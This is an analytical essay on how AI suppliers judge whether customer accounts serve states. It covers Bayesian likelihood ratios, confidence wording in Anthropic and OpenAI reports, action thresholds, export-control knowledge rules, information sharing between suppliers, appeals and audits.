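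Double counting can also be circular. If the supplier traced the "known" account to the agency partly because it shared a card with the Singapore firm, using that account as evidence against the firm counts the card twice. Caltagirone and colleagues warn of a related error in grouping hacking incidents. Two incidents may look alike only because both attackers used a public tool or the same web host. Once an analyst adds an unrelated incident to a group, later comparisons with that group bring in more.

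Suppliers that use a language model for this work should expect the same problem. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives models reports that partly repeat one another and compares the models' conclusions with exact probabilities. It cites earlier studies in which models could recognise that reports shared an origin but did not reliably account for it.

The best protection against faked evidence is evidence from a different kind of source. The American investigation of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US defence and research networks that came to light in 1998, began with digital traces. According to Rid and Buchanan, military intelligence staff then added intercepted communications, human sources and even old aerial photographs of suspect buildings, to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. A hacker who faked the digital traces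 would have had no influence over the photographs. AI suppliers lack such photographs, but they can use procurement notices, staff pages and outside tips.

Anthropic had such a tip in a case from the Central African Republic, where a Russian speaker in Bangui used Claude to write daily material for a radio station and to draft staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The research group All Eyes On Wagner, which had reported that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station, alerted Anthropic to the network. Anthropic says the group's reporting helped it to start its review and independently confirmed who the people were. The confirmation is less independent if Anthropic's investigators knew the names before they opened the accounts, because the names may have influenced how they read unclear details, though the loyalty clauses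 would be hard to misread.

*A Modular Approach to Automatic Cyber Threat Attribution using Opinion Pools* (2024) describes a way to limit the effect of planted clues. Several programs each analyse one type of evidence and assign a probability to every suspect. The system multiplies the probabilities from each pair of programs, so a suspect scores well in a pair only if both programs give it a high probability. It then averages the results across all pairs. With five programs there are ten pairs, and a planted clue that affects one program affects only four of them. However, averaging also dilutes a genuine clue that only one program detects.

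The chance that evidence is planted or mistaken also limits how strong any single clue can be. Suppose that half of all state accounts, and only 1 in 2,000 others, would upload a document with an agency's internal letterhead. The likelihood ratio is 1,000. If another 1 percent of the other accounts would appear to do so because somebody forged the document or the investigator misread it, the ratio falls to about 48. This is why *A defense of Columbo* argues that ten separate clues are better than one clue that is nominally as strong as all ten together.

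### Whether the numbers are worth having

Rid and Buchanan would probably dislike this calculation. They call attribution an art that no technical routine can "formalise, calculate, quantify, or fully automate". They write that abstraction can hide a lack of insight, and they suspect that the Diamond Model's mathematical notation already implies more precision than the evidence supports.

The Singapore example gives them some support. After the correction for double counting, the calculation uses the ratios 3, 15, 4 and 2. The true probability is 26 percent if each ratio is 1.5 times too high and 90 percent if each is 1.5 times too low. Errors of that size would be unsurprising in ratios that rest on an investigator's experience, so a supplier that reported "64.4 percent" would mislead its readers.

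But an investigator who refuses to write down numbers still gives weight to the revenue and the tenders, and nobody else can see how much. A colleague could find the mistake in the 12 and 10 in a minute, but would have much more trouble finding it in a sentence like "the financial and behavioural evidence points strongly to a state customer". The calculation also shows which question to ask next, since evidence about the contract could change the result a great deal, while a second look at the payment card could hardly change it.

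Likelihood ratios also go out of date. Investigators used to treat a technically advanced hacking operation as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because AI has let a hacktivist and ordinary criminals run campaigns that would have needed many specialists a year earlier. That means a ratio that may once have been 5 or 10 has fallen towards 1.

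A reasonable compromise is to use competing hypotheses to make sure the list of explanations is complete, do the Bayesian calculation with rough numbers, and report a range. For the Singapore firm, "probably, but far from certainly, serving the agency" is about as much as the invented evidence supports.

### From probability to quantity

A government that wants to know how much a state gains from AI services needs an amount as well as a probability. The usual unit of use is the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, by which suppliers measure and charge for their models. The estimate is:

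attributed use = probability × pass-through share × total use

Suppose the pass-through share is 0.7 if the claim about the agency is true, and the firm uses 2 billion tokens a month. Then 0.64 × 0.7 × 2 billion is about 0.9 billion tokens a month.

The estimate of 0.9 billion tokens is an average over two possibilities. If the claim is true, the firm sends the agency 1.4 billion tokens' worth of work, and if it is false, much less. The true figure is almost certainly not 0.9 billion, so the average is a poor guide to any one customer. It is useful for adding up many customers, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out, provided the investigator hasn't made the same mistake about all of them.

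The result changes in proportion to each input, but some inputs are much more uncertain than others.

| Change | Probability | Attributed tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 64% | 0.9 billion |
| Prior of 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 0.4 billion |
| Prior of 1 in 50 | 88% | 1.2 billion |
| Revenue and tasks counted as independent | 94% | 1.3 billion |
| Pass-through share of 0.5 | 64% | 0.6 billion |
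| Pass-through share of 0.9 | 64% | 1.2 billion |
| Another 1 billion tokens through a reseller | 64% | 1.4 billion |

The prior affects the result most, and the supplier knows less about it than about any other input. Total use can be too low even though it comes from the supplier's own billing records, because those records don't include what the firm buys from a reseller or a competitor.

The formula also leaves out any use that reaches the state when the claim is false. The claim is only that the account *mainly* serves the agency, so a firm that does a fifth of its work for the agency would make the claim false but still send the agency 0.4 billion tokens' worth of output a month. Allowing for this adds 0.36 × 0.2 × 2 billion, or about 0.14 billion, and raises the estimate to just over 1 billion.

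Token counts are a poor measure of how useful the results are to the state. A program that runs a model through a long coding task typically resends much of the earlier conversation at every step. Fifty steps of 100,000 tokens each use 5 million tokens and may produce one corrected line. A 3,000-token answer that finds the fault in a missile's guidance software could be far more useful to an army than a year of translated press cuttings. A token from a small, cheap model also isn't equivalent to one from the most capable model. Token counts are therefore most useful for comparing customers who do similar work with the same model. For other comparisons, the supplier should describe the tasks as well as the volume.

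### What "high confidence" means

Suppliers usually describe likelihood in graded words, as intelligence agencies do, rather than publish a probability. Rid and Buchanan quote Sherman Kent, an early theorist of intelligence analysis, as saying that analysts make estimates when they do not know. Rid and Buchanan want security companies to use fixed terms for degrees of probability, as the agencies do, because an estimate that is open about its limits is more credible.

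Intelligence Community Directive 203, the official standard for American intelligence analysts, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. It treats confidence separately, based on the quality of the sources and reasoning. For example, an analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. By this standard, the claim about the Singapore firm is likely, but with low confidence, because most of the numbers are guesses.

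In the cases below, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attaches numbers to the terms it uses to express confidence, so readers have to check what evidence accompanies each term and exactly which claim it applies to. For example, Anthropic has high confidence that four users who wrote news items with Claude passed them to Russian state media, but it doesn't express that confidence about who in the Russian government, if anyone, decided what the items said.

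Rid and Buchanan divide an investigation into a technical level (how did it happen?), an operational level (what was the operation?) and a strategic level (who is responsible, and why?), and they expect uncertainty to grow from each level to the next. A supplier may therefore be nearly certain that two accounts share a card, fairly sure that both work for one client, and unsure whether a minister knows about the work.

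### The operation linked to Emirati officials

The operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates is a good test of the phrase "high confidence", because Anthropic describes some of its evidence. One person ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In hundreds of sessions, an instruction file gave the persona the mission of breaking up the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the Emirates have banned. Besides the fake influencers, the front organisation and the UN testimony, the operation included files that the user compiled on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN experts who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan.

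Three signals point to the Emirates: the choice of targets, the instruction file naming senior officials as recipients, and Anthropic's finding that the user had paid for the network of fake accounts. The targets alone are weak evidence, since other governments and private groups also oppose the Brotherhood. The file is much stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why anybody would repeat officials' names to a chatbot in hundreds of sessions unless the work was meant for them.

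A freelancer hoping to sell the work to those officials could have written the same file and would have picked the same targets. The file and the targets therefore overlap as signals, as the Singapore firm's revenue and tenders do. The spending helps separate the two explanations, because few freelancers would pay for 300 fake accounts before they had a client. It would help more if Anthropic had said where the user got the money.

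"High confidence" seems justified for the claim that the officials were the intended recipients. Anthropic goes further in its heading by calling the operation "UAE-directed", which implies that somebody in the government gave instructions. Anthropic may have unpublished evidence for this. The report's wording about the results also varies. In the case study, Anthropic says it could not confirm whether the testimony reached its audience, but an earlier summary mentions testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", apparently the same testimony. People who read only the summary will get a firmer claim than the investigators made.

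### Weaker words

"Consistent with" is one of the weakest phrases in these reports. It means that the evidence is what one would expect if the claim were true, but a likelihood ratio also depends on how often the same evidence would appear if the claim were false. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking hacker with the handle "JackPoterz" whose methods and targets, mostly in Ukraine, were "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage". The targets included more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and several drone makers, which few ordinary criminals would choose. Anthropic also found that its evidence fitted public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

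"Nexus" means an unspecified connection, so a "state-nexus" group may consist of officers, contractors or volunteers whom officials tolerate. The term is appropriate when investigators don't know which, but it isn't evidence that the state gave orders.

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a set of accounts that their user called a "water army". An X account that posted one of these accounts' cartoons of President Trump also posted images mocking Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines. Accounts from an older operation, which OpenAI calls "Nine-emdash Line", had shared the same images. OpenAI judged this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", but said it added to the impression of a nexus of activity that amplified Chinese influence efforts.

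OpenAI was right to be careful, because anyone can copy a picture. It was more willing to connect the campaign with another group of X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. Those accounts had reposted material the campaign made with ChatGPT. Accounts from both groups also once quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it appeared to be fake, had few or no followers, and were created in late 2025. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were "likely" part of one network.

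The two judgements differ because their likelihood ratios differ. Unrelated propagandists who support the same government will often share the same image, but will much less often pick the same obscure post on the same afternoon from accounts of the same age.

OpenAI also thought the users were likely supporting activities aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but this assessment does not identify who paid for the work.

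### How often such judgements are right

There appears to be no published test of how often AI suppliers attribute accounts correctly. Outsiders usually can't check individual cases either. Anthropic had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the hacking campaign it reported in November 2025, but it didn't publish the technical indicators outsiders would need to check the attribution.

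Research on hacking gives some indirect and discouraging evidence. According to *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), different companies often name conflicting culprits for the same activity. When two companies name different groups, at least one must be wrong, unless they are using two names for one group, which happens often. In *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025) found 3,287 names for hacking groups in 13,371 reports. They doubt that the industry will agree on a common standard, because companies would have to share sensitive private data to check that two names mean the same group. Inconsistent naming makes both agreement and disagreement hard to measure.

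Attributions also change as evidence comes in. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) follows the judgements of Microsoft, ESET and CrowdStrike about an attack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022, which investigators eventually traced to a unit of Russian military intelligence. Adamov and Carlsson then had statistical programs and ChatGPT attribute the attack, and concluded that AI with proper fine-tuning can solve the attribution problem. One attack whose perpetrator is already known is weak evidence for that, particularly if the model's training data could have included reports about it.

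Simulations avoid that difficulty because the researchers know who did what. *ARCANE* (2026) used a Bayesian network to recognise simulated attackers over 18 months. Its average confidence stayed between about 15 and 20 percent and didn't improve with time, while a high-confidence attribution required 85 percent. *CLOUDBURST* (2026) considered ten candidate attackers and never assigned any of them a probability above about 52 percent, which is much better than a one-in-ten guess but a poor basis for an accusation. *ARCANE* attributes its low confidence to skilled attackers resembling one another in everything a defender can observe. However, simulated attackers are only as distinctive as their designers make them, and real attackers sometimes reveal identifying details, such as their job title, in a prompt.

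Intelligence forecasts have been tested better than attributions. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysts' forecasts were too cautious, so making their probabilities more extreme improved them. Forecasts can be checked this way because the predicted event eventually happens or doesn't, but an attribution can stay unresolved for decades, since neither the state nor its contractor has any reason to confirm it.

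A supplier could still check its accuracy by recording a probability with each judgement at the time, then comparing the record with later court cases, leaks, confessions and successful appeals by customers. Cases that reach a court or a newspaper aren't a representative sample, and the supplier would need many of them to learn much. If "high confidence" is supposed to mean right nine times in ten, a supplier that is right only seven times in ten would still have about a 15 percent chance of getting at least nine of its first ten resolved cases right.

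## Acting on an uncertain judgement

The investigator who estimated a 64 percent chance that the Singapore firm mainly serves a state agency had already chosen to look at that firm. A supplier that screens all its customers has no particular reason to suspect most of them, so evidence of the same quality leads it to make many more mistakes.

Suppose a supplier has 100,000 accounts, of which 500 are state-linked. Its test catches 90 percent of the state-linked accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. That gives 450 correct flags and 1,990 false ones, so only about 18 percent of the flags are right, even though the test's likelihood ratio is 45, compared with 12 for the best signal in the Singapore example. If the supplier ran the test only on 1,000 accounts that shared a payment card with a known agency account, and half of those were state-linked, 450 flags would be right and 10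 wrong.

Catching more of the state-linked accounts would barely make the test's flags more reliable. Even if it caught all 500, only 20 percent of the accounts it flagged would be state-linked. Cutting the rate of false flags from 2 percent to 0.2 percent instead would raise that share to 69 percent, but few signals have so low a rate.

### Staged review

A supplier can instead use the first test only to decide which accounts get a second one. If the second test confirms 80 percent of the state-linked accounts it checks and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the others, it produces 360 correct flags and about 100 false ones. About 78 percent of the flags are then correct, and investigators read about 460 files instead of 100,000.

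Each stage also misses some state-linked users, 140 of the 500 by this point. The 5 percent is probably optimistic, because a second check of similar evidence will flag many of the same innocent customers again. The 1,990 whom the first test wrongly flagged are unusual people, such as translators of police documents who use a VPN. The second stage should therefore use a different kind of evidence. For instance, software could first compare payment and connection records, then the supplier could ask the remaining customers whom the work is for, and staff would read conversations only if the answers didn't settle the matter. This order also spares most innocent customers from having a stranger read their prompts.

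Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigation to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million accounts banned for violations of every kind in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That is too many for people to investigate most of them, so software must have made nearly all of those decisions alone.

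### The action threshold

A 64 percent chance may be ample reason to ask a customer a question but a poor reason to accuse it in public, because a mistaken accusation would do more harm than an unnecessary question.

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *W* the cost of acting when it is false, and *M* the cost of a miss, which means doing nothing when the claim is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

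*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the supplier doesn't have to put a price on either. The costs below are invented.

| Action | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Justified at 64%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checks | 1 | 4 | 20% | Yes |
| Closing the account | 3 | 2 | 60% | Barely |
| Naming the firm publicly | 9 | 1 | 90% | No |

An extra check takes an honest firm an afternoon, while skipping it could leave a state agency's use unexamined for months. Publicly naming a firm can drive away its customers, and a supplier loses little by not naming it, because the supplier can still close the account.

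Modest errors in the likelihood ratios behind the 64 percent estimate could put the true figure anywhere from 26 to 90 percent. Extra checks are justified across that whole range, so the supplier can order them without refining the estimate. Whether to close the account is less clear. If the firm's veto and its joint posts came from the same agreement, the probability falls to 43 percent and the supplier should hold off on closing it.

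A flag from the screening test alone gives a probability of 18 percent, just below the threshold for these extra checks. An automated question that takes the customer a minute might have a threshold of 10 percent, if asking unnecessarily has a weight of 1 and failing to ask when it was warranted has a weight of 9. This is another reason to start with the least burdensome step.

The weight given to a miss should include only the harm that the action would prevent. The platform that served virologists on a state grant was back within days of Anthropic's ban. If closing the Singapore firm's account would prevent only half the harm, the weight given to a miss drops from 2 to 1 and the threshold rises to 75 percent.

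The formula's main weakness is that it favours whoever decides how to weigh each error. A wrongful closure mostly harms the customer, so a supplier that counts only its own lost fees will close accounts too readily. When a security service uses an account to track dissidents, failing to close it harms the dissidents, who, like the customer, have no say in the weighting.

### What an exporter "knows"

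American export rules also set a threshold, though not a numerical one. Many licence requirements apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. BIS defines this to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", and infers such awareness when people consciously disregard facts or deliberately avoid learning them.

BIS has never said how likely something must be to count as a "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not", but the current definition still uses "high probability". A 64 percent judgement would have met the 2004 wording, but it is unclear whether it meets the current one.

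The case of Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, gives some idea of how much evidence is enough. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes the evidence behind the company's guilty plea and $140 million settlement in July 2025. China's National University of Defense Technology had been on the Entity List since 2015, but Cadence kept selling to a buyer called Central South CAD Center, whose address closely matched one on the university's campus. The centre's staff used the university's email addresses, and Cadence's technicians installed hardware at university sites. Finance staff could find no credit history for the centre and no trace of it online. In 2019 Cadence asked the centre for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, but this did not protect it.

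Cadence had one export control officer, and the government did not allege that this person knew any of these facts. American law lets prosecutors combine what a company's employees know separately, though they can't establish intent that way. Evidence at an AI supplier is also spread across teams, so the payments team may know about a shared card and the sales team about a ministry client, while the investigators have seen only the prompts.

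A chatbot subscription isn't normally an export, so this standard mostly applies to sellers of chips and software. The November 2026 remote access rule also presumes these sellers have knowledge when a data centre operator can't or won't disclose enough about its customers.

The presumption makes more sense as an incentive than as an estimate of probability. The data centre has the facts and the seller doesn't, and without the presumption a data centre with something to hide would do best to keep no records. As an estimate, the presumption would be far too high. Suppose one data centre in 200 serves forbidden customers above the limit, and half of those refuse to answer, compared with a tenth of the rest. A refusal then raises the probability from 0.5 percent to only about 2.5 percent.

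The same presumption would be harsh on small AI customers. A law firm may be unable to name its clients, and a freelancer may not know who ordered the work from the agency that hired them. An AI supplier could reasonably limit a large account whose owner doesn't say who the work is for, but that silence would hardly justify calling the owner a state agent.

### Who should decide

When a provider sells directly, it has the prompts and payment details and can switch off the account, so it can act quickly and reverse a mistake. It also has commercial interests. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it has accused of distillation, and any provider may be reluctant to lose a large customer. When a provider sells through a cloud platform, the platform is better placed to judge who the customer is.

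Governments have intelligence that no company can collect, and companies can challenge their decisions in court, as WuXi AppTec and Hesai did. In those cases, officials relied on a misread percentage and withheld evidence that the companies could have corrected. Diplomacy can also affect government decisions. For example, the Commerce Department kept DeepSeek off its blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

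A government can also make this judgement for a company. WilmerHale explains that, under the remote access rule, BIS may notify a company individually that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain persons or destinations. Once notified, the exporter no longer has to estimate whether the customer is a risk. This is fairer to exporters than leaving them to guess at "high probability", but the customer may have no way to find out what information the officials relied on.

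A fourth possibility is a shared clearing house that matches reports from several suppliers. It could spot an operator who keeps an account with each of five companies, but one mistaken entry could shut an innocent customer out of all five.

The harm a mistake could do is a good guide to who should make each decision. Suppliers can decide on extra checks and on account closures they can reverse. Measures that bind every supplier should come from a government, because a court can review them. A clearing house is safest when it passes on evidence and lets each supplier reach its own conclusion.

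### What suppliers can tell each other

The closest thing to a clearing house is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the first three had begun sharing information through the forum to detect distillation. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called this a strong first step but thought further sharing would need more explicit government oversight.

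The collaboration is limited. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. They were worried about antitrust law, because an agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to refuse the same customer can look like a boycott. Meserole has an interest in looser rules, and rivalry probably also limits the companies' cooperation. The forum has no start-up members, and an operator that the big suppliers exclude may well turn to a start-up.

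The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, has suggested sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. Two suppliers that find the same code on their lists know they received the same prompt, without showing it to each other. Comparing hashes would work well against the Alibaba campaign, in which every request carried the same inserted instruction. It would fail against an operator who changes one letter each time, because the code would be completely different.

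There is a precedent for easing the antitrust worry. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, partly because such a statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and Congress wrote the protection into law the next year. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would do something similar for AI. A company that relied on it would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address the risks the bill covers. The Just Security article argues that companies could hardly abuse the bill, but its writers developed an earlier version of the proposal, so that claim deserves some caution.

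A card number or network address can identify a person, so European data protection law also requires a supplier to have a legal basis for passing it to a competitor. Preventing fraud may provide one. But a note that a named engineer might work for a foreign army can harm the engineer more than a fraud warning would, and the engineer may never learn that the note exists.

Sharing judgements can also spread a mistake. Suppose one supplier closes an account at 64 percent confidence, and two others close theirs because the first did. If the first supplier then takes their closures as confirmation, it has counted its own evidence three times. A tip is better treated as a reason to investigate. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a user who had returned to its platform after a ban. Anthropic ran its own investigation, identified the Kenyan operator who wrote posts in batches of fifty, and found no evidence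 of government involvement.

### Notice and appeal

Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists general reasons for a ban, such as repeated violations or opening an account from an unsupported location. Banned users can appeal by logging in and filling in a form. A user banned because Anthropic believed they were a state contractor would presumably see one of these general reasons, which would be little help if they were trying to show that the contract ended years ago.

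Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of the appeals. In the previous half-year, 1,700 of 52,000 appeals succeeded, about 3 percent, according to Anthropic figures quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign against account lockouts. The higher rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. Total bans also rose nearly eightfold, from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for late 2025.

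Neither set of figures gives the share of bans that were wrong. Fewer than 4 percent of banned users appealed, and the rest include spammers who opened new accounts and honest customers who gave up. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason, so they can't be used to estimate how often it mistakes someone for a state-linked user.

Suppliers can fairly object to explaining their decisions, since a customer who learns that a shared card gave them away will use a different card next time. But a supplier can state its conclusion without revealing its method. If the supplier said "We believe this account mainly serves a government agency", the Singapore firm could reply with invoices and contracts, while a real agency contractor would learn very little. No AI Lockout asks for "a real review, a real reason, and a way back", and stating the conclusion would partly provide all three.

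A supplier with a good appeals process can also justify acting on weaker evidence, as long as it doesn't restore the accounts of state users who appeal with a plausible story. If the supplier quickly reverses half of its wrongful closures and makes up those customers' losses, the expected harm from a wrong closure falls from 3 to 1.5, and the threshold for closing an account falls from 60 to 43 percent.

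The Hesai ruling already requires the Pentagon to do something like this. Private suppliers have no equivalent duty in the United States. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to explain suspensions based on a user's content. Anthropic reports under the Act for some features of Claude.ai, but the duty to explain may not cover suspensions based on whom the user works for.

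### Outside audit

No outside body appears to have audited an AI supplier's attributions to states. Anthropic's September 2026 report included technical indicators of the kind missing from its November 2025 report, but no broader figures on the scale of misuse (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Such indicators help a company find the hackers on its own network, but are much less useful for checking who the hackers work for.

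An auditor could work under a confidentiality agreement, so the supplier wouldn't have to publish its methods. The auditor might draw 50 attributions at random, read the evidence and record which ones it supports. If five failed, the supplier's true error rate would probably lie between 3 and 22 percent. Even an estimate that wide would be much more useful than none, particularly when the supplier describes its attributions as "high confidence".

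Misses are much harder to audit. In the screening example, only 50 of the 97,560 accounts that the first test clears are state-linked, so an auditor would have to read about 2,000 cleared accounts to expect to find one. A more practical audit would start from outside evidence, such as defence contract awards, and check whether the supplier had flagged the winners that were its customers.

Suppliers might respond to audits by publishing less. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knew about the September cases only because Anthropic had investigated and disclosed them. He expects companies to stop sharing such findings unless somebody encourages or requires them to. Penalising suppliers for every error they admit would make that more likely. Auditing all of a supplier's attributions, published or not, would at least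 remove the advantage of not publishing.

### Friendly states

Anthropic seems to have treated friendly and hostile governments much alike in deciding whether a state link exists. It attributed an influence operation to Emirati officials with high confidence, but it was reluctant to accuse India in another case. There, one person in Bangladesh, rotating through 29 accounts, had produced fake news for a Bangladeshi party, and some of it also suited Indian interests. Anthropic found no evidence that any state had directed or paid for the work. It had better evidence when it linked an operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria to the Chinese government. That operator singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, and only someone working with China's domestic security services could have put pressure on those relatives.

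The consequences differ by country, though. A Chinese state laboratory loses its account because it is a state body in China, even if it uses Claude for ordinary civilian science, whereas an Emirati ministry would lose its account only for breaking the usage rules. A supplier may think that missing a state-linked user does more harm when the state is hostile, and the threshold for action allows for that. The greater harm doesn't justify assigning a higher probability on the same evidence, which would repeat, for whole countries, the mistake critics see in nationality checks.

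The number of cases a supplier finds also depends on where it looks. Suppose 1 percent of the accounts from each of two countries are state-linked, and a supplier investigates 10,000 accounts from the first and 500 from the second. If it finds every link, it will report 100 cases from the first country and 5 from the second. Anyone who used those totals as base rates would start out far more suspicious of the first country, and the next round of investigations would probably concentrate there too.

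Anthropic's surveillance cases came from China, Iran, West Africa and commercial vendors. American agencies don't appear among them, but those agencies hold their accounts openly, and Anthropic says it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude on classified networks. So the lack of an American case is very weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

The July bill would create a similar imbalance in what suppliers share. Its provision on weaponisation and theft names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Its other categories, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, apply to any state, but none seems to cover propaganda or the surveillance of dissidents. The bill would therefore protect suppliers that warned one another about a Chinese weapons project, but apparently not suppliers that shared a warning about the 300 fake influencers in the Emirati operation.
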